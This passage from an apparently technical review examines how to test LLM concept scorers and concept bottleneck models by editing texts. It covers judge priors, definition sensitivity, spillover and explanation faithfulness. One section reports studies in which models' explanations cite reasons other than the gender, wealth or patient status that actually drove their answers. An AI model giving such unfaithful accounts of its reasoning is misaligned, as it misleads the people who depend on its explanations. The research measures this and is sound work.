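A strong prior toward "violated" would produce this pattern. If the prior for "satisfied" is 0.1, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the score only to 0.31. But the pattern could also arise because the answers satisfy neither version of the criterion. The judge accepted 59.4% of the responses that Mistral-7B wrote to fit a criterion, so it can't simply have answered "violated" every time.

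The rates may not apply to concept scorers in current use. They come from only one judge, which had 7 billion parameters, and an equally small model wrote the responses. The paired responses were also whole texts instead of minimal edits, so they may differ in many ways besides the criterion.

### Changing only the speaker

A cleaner test of a prior changes only who is making the statement. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) did this with 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos, such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". They presented each statement without a party name and with each of four party names inserted after "We". Two GPT models and two Llama models classified every version as positive, neutral or negative about immigration.

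Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer had run the same experiment on ten human coders in 2018. Both studies fitted a regression in which a party name multiplies the odds of a more positive label by a constant. The table shows these constants, calculated from the published coefficients. A value of 1 means the party name has no effect.

| Party name | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | 2.9 | 8.9 |
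| Social Democrats (centre-left) | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| People's Party (centre-right) | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | 0.45 | 0.06 |

Only the names Greens and Freedom Party had a detectable effect on the human coders, whereas all four names affected the models. The table may exaggerate this difference, because random disagreement among coders pushes these constants towards 1, and the models' answers varied less from run to run.

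For a typical statement, adding the Greens' name raised the models' probability of answering "positive" from about 14% to 60%. In a regression that doesn't account for differences between statements, the increase was only 13.9 percentage points, probably because many statements were too clear for a party name to change the label. The odds formula also predicts a larger effect when the wording is ambiguous than when it is clear. In the same regression, the Freedom Party's name raised the probability of "negative" by 17.2 points.

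The name's effect is a bias if the score should measure only what the sentence itself expresses. If the score should measure the party's position, the name is legitimate evidence about what "modern and objective" means. Vallejo Vera and Driggers point out that such cues can make labels more valid if the model's priors are correct, but researchers can't easily find out what those priors are. The priors would be especially harmful in a study of change over time, because if the Freedom Party softened its position, its name would pull the scores back towards the old one and hide the change.

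A tester could run the same check on reviews by changing only the restaurant's name. If the service score changes only for ambiguous sentences, the scorer may be using context sensibly, but a change for clear sentences would be an error.

### The given definition or the model's own

A model may also have an expectation about what a concept means. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) compares several published definitions of protest, one of which includes labour strikes while another explicitly excludes them. A prompt containing only the question "Is this a protest?" leaves the definition to the model, and supplying a definition helps only if the model applies it.

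Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, tested this with codebooks, which are researchers' written definitions of categories and instructions for assigning them. In one test, they added a rule that a category doesn't apply to documents that mention an elephant, and added a sentence supporting elephants to the document. A model should reject the category only when both additions are present, and it passes only if it answers correctly with both, either one, or neither. Mistral-7B and Llama-8B did poorly. They also became less accurate when the category names were replaced with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1" or attached to the wrong definitions.

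When Halterman and Keith gave both models a definition word for word and asked for its label, the models usually answered correctly, but they had difficulty applying the definitions to new texts. For example, Mistral-7B classified support for education funding under welfare, although the codebook explicitly excludes education from that category. In one comparison, where the other explanations had already been removed from the codebook, removing the definitions too made Mistral-7B more accurate.

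*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model follows a definition that conflicts with its label. For example, a prompt might give the label "march" the definition of a rally. A model that follows the definition then labels a rally "march", while one that follows the labels' ordinary meanings labels it "rally". The table shows the average results for Mistral-7B over ten such rearrangements.

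| Texts | Followed the definition | Kept the usual label | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 10.8% | 55.8% | 33.5% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 66.2% |
| Party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 66.5% |

The protest results fit the model having a strong prior about what the labels mean. For the other two sets, most answers matched neither the definition nor the usual label, which suggests confusion more than reliance on the model's own definition. The test is also artificial, since a person who found the definition of a rally under "march" might reasonably suspect a misprint.

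Training on labelled examples made the models more accurate but generally no more faithful to the definitions. Across two models and three sets of texts, training increased the share of answers that kept the usual label by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. It reliably increased the share that followed the definition in only one of the six cases, by 2.0 points. The training examples all used the usual labels, so the models could learn to predict those labels without using the definitions. Prompts with examples that matched the rearranged definitions helped much more.

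Newer and larger models do respond to definitions, at least to ones that researchers use. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) had three models label the same texts under competing published definitions of six concepts. They compared the share of labels that differed between two definitions with the share that differed between two wordings of the same definition, which works like a placebo edit of the prompt.

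| Concept | Model | Different definition | Different wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | Gemma 4 31B | 39.5% | 5.6% |
| Protest | Claude Sonnet 5 | 47.1% | 12.0% |
| Terrorism | Qwen 3.6 27B | 22.1% | 10.9% |
| Hate speech | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.9% | 1.4% |

For every concept and model, a new definition changed more labels than a new wording did. Many of the changes were also consistent with the new definition. One text describes about a dozen people protesting outside a school. All three models counted it as a protest under a definition that requires three participants, but not under one that requires 50. When the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, made its definition stricter, Gemma changed 264 labels from "include" to "exclude" and only 10 the other way.

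These results don't show that the labels were correct, because Mamaev and colleagues didn't compare them with human ones. Some of the apparent sensitivity is also spurious. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest figure in the study, 61.0% for fake news, but it usually gave every text in a batch of up to 50 the same label, and one batch changed completely on a rerun. A low figure may mean that the model relies on its own notion of the concept, as Mamaev and colleagues suggest, or that the definitions agree on most of the texts. In the hate-speech set, no model labelled more than 3.3% of the texts as hate speech under any definition, so few labels could change.

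The two studies of definitions don't contradict each other. Mishra and colleagues used a smaller model and asked it to use familiar words in unfamiliar senses, while Mamaev and colleagues kept the familiar senses but changed what they covered. The second task is closer to concept scoring, where a designer might specify that "poor service" includes slow service but not high prices.

Hiding the label name can separate its influence from that of the definition. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) did this for a codebook on politicians who claim credit for achievements. With anonymous labels, revising the codebook still raised the average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 0.722 to 0.756 on 172 texts, so the gain can't have come from the ordinary meaning of the names. Another approach is to leave out the definition and see what the model does by default. *How Persuasive is Your Context?*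 (2025) has models rate political texts from 1 (extremely left) to 5 (extremely right), then measures how far a technical definition moves the ratings towards those of experts.

### Negative words and low ratings

Negative wording may also lead a model to expect a low rating. In *The signal is the ceiling*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) had GPT models read comments from about 10,000 baseball fans and predict the rating from 0 to 10 that each fan had given the game. The best setup's predictions were within one point of the actual rating for 69% of fans overall, 86% of those whose comments had only positive keywords, and 44% of those whose comments had only negative keywords.

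Of the predictions that were wrong by two points or more, 86% were too low. The scale causes part of this imbalance, because a prediction can't be two points too high for a fan who gave a 9 or a 10. About half the fans gave one of those scores. Without them, roughly 83% of the large errors were still too low, according to the published counts.

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. Models may have learned from online reviews to expect low ratings alongside negative words, which is wrong for fans who complain about the queues but enjoyed the game. The fans' comments may also leave out what determined their rating, such as the excitement of a win, in which case even a perfect reader would make the same error. A prompt that told GPT-4.1 not to penalise isolated complaints too heavily reduced the average underestimate from 0.96 to 0.83 points, which fits the first explanation but leaves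 most of the gap.

The study comes from Dimension Labs, whose software ran the predictions, and it compares different comments without editing any. Asking people to predict the ratings from the same comments could help distinguish between the explanations. If their predictions are also too low, the information is missing from the text. If only the model's predictions are too low, the cause is more likely a prior.

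### Judges that doubt the facts

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that judges mark a sentence down for contradicting what they have learned, though the evidence so far might suggest otherwise. Nine models wrote sentences from structured facts about Czech and Slovak subjects. Some facts were real, some had real names or dates swapped in from elsewhere, and some contained invented ones. Two language-model judges, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully each sentence reported the facts supplied, whether or not those facts were true.

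In a separate step, the judges classified 540 of the sentences as factual, counterfactual or fictional. People had already rated these sentences for faithfulness. The table omits the few classified as fictional.

| Judge | Judge's classification | Judge's average score | People's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | factual | 4.38 | 4.33 |
| Kimi K3 | counterfactual | 4.05 | 3.77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | factual | 3.79 | 3.99 |
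| DeepSeek V4 Pro | counterfactual | 3.69 | 3.94 |

Kimi scored the sentences it classified as counterfactual 0.33 points lower than those it classified as factual, but people rated them 0.57 points lower, so the counterfactual ones were apparently less faithful. DeepSeek's difference was only 0.10 points, compared with 0.05 for people, and could be due to chance. DeepSeek scored both groups lower than people did, by 0.2 points or slightly more, so its lower scores had little to do with whether it classified a sentence as factual.

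The test may have been too easy, because the judge models had little knowledge of the subjects. DeepSeek classified 45% of the counterfactual sentences as factual, and Kimi classified 44% of the factual ones as counterfactual. The odds formula would predict small effects from such weak priors. Kimi's scores also slightly favored real facts, exceeding people's scores by 0.35 points for sentences based on real facts and by 0.16 for those based on altered ones.

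Telling the judge what to expect had a larger effect on DeepSeek. When a line in the prompt stated whether the facts were real, altered or invented, its average score rose by 0.15 points and its agreement with people fell. Rerunning it without changes moved the average by less than 0.02 points. Kimi's average rose by 0.05 points, which was within the variation between reruns.

The models that wrote the sentences sometimes replaced the supplied facts with what they had learned. Given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the historical date. To test whether a scorer relies on prior knowledge, testers should therefore include texts that contradict well-known facts, since the scorer may have no expectations about obscure ones.

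## What the edits show about a whole concept bottleneck model

In a concept bottleneck model, an edit to the text changes the concept scores, and the predictor computes a new label from them. A tester who records both steps can see which score changes led to the new label, including changes in the scores of concepts the tester didn't edit.

### Following one edit to the label

In an invented example, a linear predictor of star ratings gives service a weight of 0.5, food 0.9 and ambiance 0.2. A tester edits a review so that a friendly waiter becomes rude, scores both versions on each concept, and multiplies each change in score by that concept's weight.

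| Concept | Change in score | Weight | Change in predicted stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.40 |
| Food | −0.3 | 0.9 | −0.27 |
| Ambiance | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.02 |
| Total | | | −0.69 |

If *w_j* is the weight of concept *j* and Δ*s_j* is the change in its score, the prediction changes by the sum of *w_j*Δ*s_j* over all concepts. The constant in the formula cancels because it is the same for both texts.

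The predicted rating falls by 0.69 stars, and 0.29 of that (42%) comes from changes in the food and ambiance scores, even though the edit did not target either concept. The food score moved less than half as far as the service score, but its weight is nearly twice as large. Small unintended changes in concept scores can therefore have a large effect on the predicted label. Some of these changes may be legitimate, so the tester should first subtract any that human raters also report.

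The weights alone also understate how much service matters. Given the weight of 0.5, a reader would expect a fall of 0.8 in the service score to lower the rating by 0.40 stars, but the edit lowers it by 0.69 stars, as if the weight were 0.86. The explanation for the edited review would also attribute part of the lower rating to the food, although the diner describes the food in the same words as before.

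Spillover can hide an effect as well as exaggerate it. If the rude waiter made the food score rise by 0.4 and the ambiance score by 0.2, perhaps because the praise for them now stood out, the contributions from service, food and ambiance would be −0.40, +0.36 and +0.04. These sum to zero, so the label wouldn't change, and a tester who looked only at the label would conclude that the model ignores service.

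For a yes/no label, the weighted sum usually gives log-odds, so the decomposition applies to the log-odds rather than the probability. The same fall in log-odds can lower one probability much more than another, as with the two restaurants in the previous section.

### Overwriting a score by hand

A tester can also leave the text alone and overwrite a concept score, an intervention that concept bottleneck models were designed to allow. Lowering the service score by 0.8 this way lowers the prediction by 0.40 stars and leaves the other scores unchanged. The text edit lowered the prediction by 0.69 stars, and the difference of 0.29 is the spillover. For a linear predictor, the result of overwriting a score follows directly from its weight. The test is more informative for a complicated predictor, where no single number measures how much a score matters.

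Overwriting a concept score shows that the predictor uses it. It can't show whether the score depends on what the text says about the concept, because the test doesn't involve the text.

A model can even pass with meaningless concepts. Let *S* be the quality of the service and *F* the quality of the food, and suppose the correct rating is *S* + *F*. The model has one score labelled "parking", which equals *S* + 3*F*, and another labelled "music", which equals *S* − *F*. A predictor that gives each a weight of 0.5 computes

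0.5(*S* + 3*F*) + 0.5(*S* − *F*) = *S* + *F*

and is right every time. Overwriting either score changes the rating, so both pass that test. But a complaint about the parking changes neither score, while a rude waiter changes both.

A score can also pass the text test and fail the overwriting test if it tracks its concept but has a weight of zero.

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem in the parking example also arises in image classifiers. Bottlenecks made of random combinations of a classifier's activations could reach competitive accuracy. The paper also proves that, under simplifying assumptions, the predictor can recover the activations exactly. If the activations vary in only *m* independent directions, *m* random scores are generally enough to solve for them, much as the predictor above solves for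 *S* + *F*. The experiments used images, but the algebra doesn't depend on the kind of input.

*Gated Concept Adapters* describes a text system that learns its concepts during training and names them afterwards. Its developers remove the concept dimensions that most support a prediction and compare the effect with that of removing the same number at random. They state that a larger effect shows that the predictor relies on the removed dimensions, but doesn't prove that every dimension is a clean concept. The test is easy to pass, because in a linear predictor, removing the largest contributions to a label lowers its score more than removing typical ones, whatever the dimensions mean.

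### How published text bottlenecks checked their scores

Developers of text bottlenecks have mostly compared the concept scores with labels or relied on the accuracy of the final prediction. Ludan and colleagues compared the scores in their Text Bottleneck Models with crowd workers' labels, with the mixed results described in the first section. *ClinStructor* (2025), a paper on a system for structuring clinical notes, criticises their evaluation for using small datasets of about 250 examples.

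Sun and colleagues designed a second human study for their system, CB-LLM, in addition to the ratings of each unit's most active texts described in the first section. Workers saw two models' explanations for the same text and chose the better one. Each explanation listed the concepts that contributed most to the prediction, calculated as in the table above. The workers could judge only whether a list suited the text. If a review complains about a rude waiter and cold food, "rude staff" looks right on the list even if the unit with that name responds only to the review's general tone.

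Sun and colleagues also treat accuracy as evidence about the concept scores. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on four datasets. The "correction" sets a concept's training score to zero for every text outside the concept's class.

| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM without correction | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| CB-LLM with correction | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
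| Bottleneck with language-model labels | 92.7 | 95.3 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
| Ordinary classifier (RoBERTa) | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |

Sun and colleagues' figures show that CB-LLM without the correction performs worse than the bottleneck with language-model labels on three of the four datasets, although their text says it significantly outperforms that bottleneck. The correction therefore accounts for most of CB-LLM's advantage, and they conclude from the gain that the correction repairs inaccurate concept scores.

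The correction may also raise accuracy by adding information about the class label to the scores. Suppose every original score were a random positive number. After the correction, negative reviews would have nonzero scores only for negative concepts, and positive reviews only for positive ones. A layer trained on these scores would still learn to separate the two classes, although it couldn't tell "rude staff" from "cold food". We would expect accuracy to rise whether or not the individual scores improved, so higher accuracy doesn't show that they did.

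Tan and colleagues' system, C3M, combines human-labelled concepts with concepts from ChatGPT. Bhan and colleagues report that it performs about as well as ordinary classifiers, which leaves the same question open. Their own system, CT-CBM, can take its concept labels from a small language model. They also measure how well CT-CBM detects the concepts. If they score detection against the small model's labels, a high score shows that CT-CBM reproduces that model's judgements, including its mistakes.

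Researchers disagree about which systems work. Sun and colleagues say that CB-LLM gives faithful explanations, unlike Text Bottleneck Models and C3M. Bhan and colleagues say that CT-CBM detects concepts accurately but CB-LLM does not. Running the same edited reviews through all four systems would compare them directly.

None of these checks involves editing a text to see whether the concept scores change to match. I found no published test of that kind for Text Bottleneck Models, C3M, CB-LLM, CT-CBM or *Gated Concept Adapters*, although one may exist.

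The closest procedure is in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), which maps how concepts lead to a language model's predictions. The model under study proposes the concepts, scores them and rewrites the texts. For example, to reduce the evidence for sensitivity to light, it might change "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light" to "I feel a strong headache since this morning." The program keeps a rewrite only if the target score changes as intended and at most one or two other scores change. Otherwise the model tries again, up to five times.

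An edit test would count the rejected rewrites as results, because they may reveal insensitivity or spillover. Discarding them makes the scorer look better than it is. The rejection rate would be worth reporting but hard to interpret, because the same model writes and scores the edits, so a rejection could come from a bad edit or a bad score. The system also isn't a true bottleneck, since the language model predicts the label from the text, not the scores.

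### Claimed and actual influence

Other researchers edit concepts in a text to measure their effect on a model's answer, without asking the model for concept scores. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares this effect with the model's own explanation. In the paper's opening example, GPT-3.5 preferred a 26-year-old woman to a 54-year-old man for a nursing job in 74% of 100 trials. When the applicants swapped genders and nothing else changed, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender.

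Matton and colleagues calculate two numbers for each concept in a question:

- The actual effect is how far the probabilities of the answers shift when an edit changes the concept. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes.
- The claimed effect is the share of the model's explanations that cite the concept as a reason.

The faithfulness of the explanations is the correlation between the two across a question's concepts. The table shows four concepts from two questions. One asks which of two volunteers at a bake sale is incompetent, and the other asks how to treat a patient who has collapsed.

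| Model | Concept | Actual effect | Claimed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | the volunteers' wealth | 0.64 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | what the volunteers were doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | the patient's mental status | 0.32 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | the patient's vital signs | 0.07 | 100% |

These cases are striking, but they come from small samples. On 30 questions about social bias, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical questions, it was 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. The 90% intervals are wide (0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o on social bias), so the ranking of the models is uncertain. Their developers have since replaced all three models.

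The bake-sale question also shows why the kind of edit matters. All three models almost always answered "undetermined" to the original. When an edit removed the mention of the men's wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help, so mentioning wealth had made them more cautious. When an edit swapped which man was rich, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose the man who had asked for help, who was now rich, which revealed a bias.

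The same comparison would also work for a concept bottleneck model. In the star-rating example, the claimed effect of the service edit is the 0.40 stars that the explanation attributes to service, and the actual effect is 0.69. Correlating claimed and actual effects across concepts would show whether the explanation gets the concepts' relative importance right, but not whether it gets the sizes of the effects right, because doubling every actual effect would leave the correlation unchanged.

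In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) try to make a model's answer fit its explanation. The model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model then deletes from the question every concept that the explanation didn't cite as an influence on the answer, and the first model answers the shortened question without seeing the original.

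This worked best on factual questions with a planted hint about the answer, where the correlation between actual and claimed effects rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. The gains were smaller on questions about social bias, and the intervals overlapped. The correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for Gemma but only from 0.78 to 0.79 for Qwen3.5-9B, which credited different concepts in different runs. Deleting those concepts removed some hidden influences but introduced about as many new ones.

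Luo and colleagues also report a perfect score for how often explanations mention a hint that changed the answer. The method guarantees this score by deleting any hint that the explanation leaves out. It does nothing about concepts that an explanation cites but that had no effect on the answer.

In a concept bottleneck model, hidden influences enter mainly through the scorer, which usually receives the whole text even when it scores a single concept. One could apply Luo and colleagues' idea to the scorer by deleting the sentences about food before scoring service. They tested the idea on answers to questions, so it is unknown whether it would reduce spillover between concept scores. It would also remove evidence about service from a review that says the food was cold because the waiter forgot it.

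### Effects on the label in LIBERTy

Toker and colleagues also measure effects on a predicted label, using *LIBERTy*'s pairs of generated texts. They grade explanation methods partly by order-faithfulness, which is how often a method correctly ranks the effects of two concept changes. Guessing would score about 0.5. The best method, which looks for similar existing texts that differ in the concept, scored 0.74. Having a language model edit the text scored 0.49.

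Earlier research on CEBaB found the opposite ranking. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models can closely imitate the human edits in CEBaB, whereas a *LIBERTy* pair also changes whatever depends on the edited concept. The ranking of methods therefore depends partly on how the reference pairs were made.

They also compared each model's sensitivity with the true effect in the causal model that generated the texts. The table shows three concepts from the task of predicting workplace violence. Each figure is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the possible labels.

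| | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 1.27 | 1.15 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5, trained on the task | 1.31 | 1.05 | 0.69 |
| DeBERTa, trained on the task | 1.19 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1, prompted | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that prompted models respond less to demographic concepts, and they suspect that developers trained them to. Most of the figures fit this, but GPT-4o's response to race was the largest of the five models tested and exceeded the true effect. There is also no reason to expect a prompted model to match an invented causal model it has had no exposure to.

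A model could still score a concept accurately when the figure is low. Testing whether it does would require, for example, asking GPT-4o for each nurse's gender and checking the answer against the recorded value.

### Repairing a concept that fails

When a concept score fails its edit tests, the designer can drop the concept, redefine it, split it into simpler questions or retrain the scorer. Only dropping concepts has been tested in one of the named text bottlenecks, and that test used labels instead of edits.

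Bhan and colleagues choose concepts for CT-CBM by multiplying each candidate's importance by the F1 score of its probe, which tends to exclude concepts that the probe detects poorly. A rare concept can also rank low, even when its probe ranks texts perfectly, because the probe marks about half of all texts as showing the concept. If only 5% of texts show it and the probe ranks all of them at the top, the probe has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.10, which gives an F1 score of only 0.18.

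Dropping a concept also changes what the other weights mean. Suppose a predictor uses only food and service, with weights of 0.9 and 0.5. Suppose also that reviews scoring one point higher on food score, on average, 0.6 points higher on service. If the designer drops service and refits the predictor, the weight on food rises to 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2. Part of the effect of service then appears in the explanations as an effect of food.

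Redefining a concept takes little effort, and revising a codebook did improve agreement with human labels in the study of politicians' credit claims. But new wording can replace one error with another. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) recounts a study in which language models labelled texts for appeals to authority. At first, the models applied the label 96% more often than people did. When the prompt included worked examples, they applied it to the same texts 38% less often than people did. The tester should therefore rerun both the target and the off-target edits after any redefinition.

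Pita proposes a method called grain calibration, which splits a concept into yes/no questions, or clauses. The model answers each clause separately and quotes the passage that justifies its answer, and an explicit rule combines the answers. Pita's example is care, a concept from moral foundations theory. A text counts as care only if it refers to suffering or vulnerability, the welfare of a sentient being is at stake, and the writer takes an evaluative stance. A clinical report of an injury doesn't meet the last condition, even if it contains many words for harm.

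For a concept that is either present or absent, the rule is a logistic regression fitted to human labels. The researcher compares its weights with the theory. If the clause about the writer's stance has a weight near zero, the instrument leaves out something the definition requires, so the researcher rewrites the clause and fits the rule again. "Poor service" could have clauses for whether the text describes a problem, whether the staff caused it and whether the diner minded. Mentioning a terrible lobster should then change the answer to the first clause at most.

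Pita leaves the full demonstration to a later paper, so the method is still untested. Pita also concedes that a path open to inspection can still be wrong. A model may answer every clause from the same general impression, in which case the weights would describe a structure that the answers don't have. Text edits could test for this directly by changing the correct answer to one clause at a time.

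Retraining requires a scorer that the designer can train, such as a probe or the small networks of Yu and Zhao. With *s*(*x*) and *s*(*x*′) again standing for the scores before and after the edit, the training objective could add two penalties:

- For a target edit that should raise the score by at least *m*, the penalty is max(0, *m* − (*s*(*x*′) − *s*(*x*))).
- For an off-target edit, the penalty is (*s*(*x*′) − *s*(*x*))².

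The closest evidence comes from Xing and colleagues, who trained sentiment classifiers on edited reviews. The classifiers may have improved partly by learning patterns in the edits. Luo and colleagues cite research with a different aim, which trains models on counterfactuals to improve the models' explanations.

Ordinary human labels may already help. Pita describes a study by Ashwin and colleagues in which language models labelled 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For ten of the 19 concepts, the models' errors depended on who was speaking. A supervised model trained on human labels had this problem with only one concept.

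After any successful repair, the designer has to refit the predictor, because the old weights may depend on the spillover. In the star-rating example, a perfectly selective scorer with the old weights would lower the prediction by only 0.40 stars when the waiter becomes rude. If diners actually take off 0.69 stars, the weight on service has to rise from 0.5 to 0.86.
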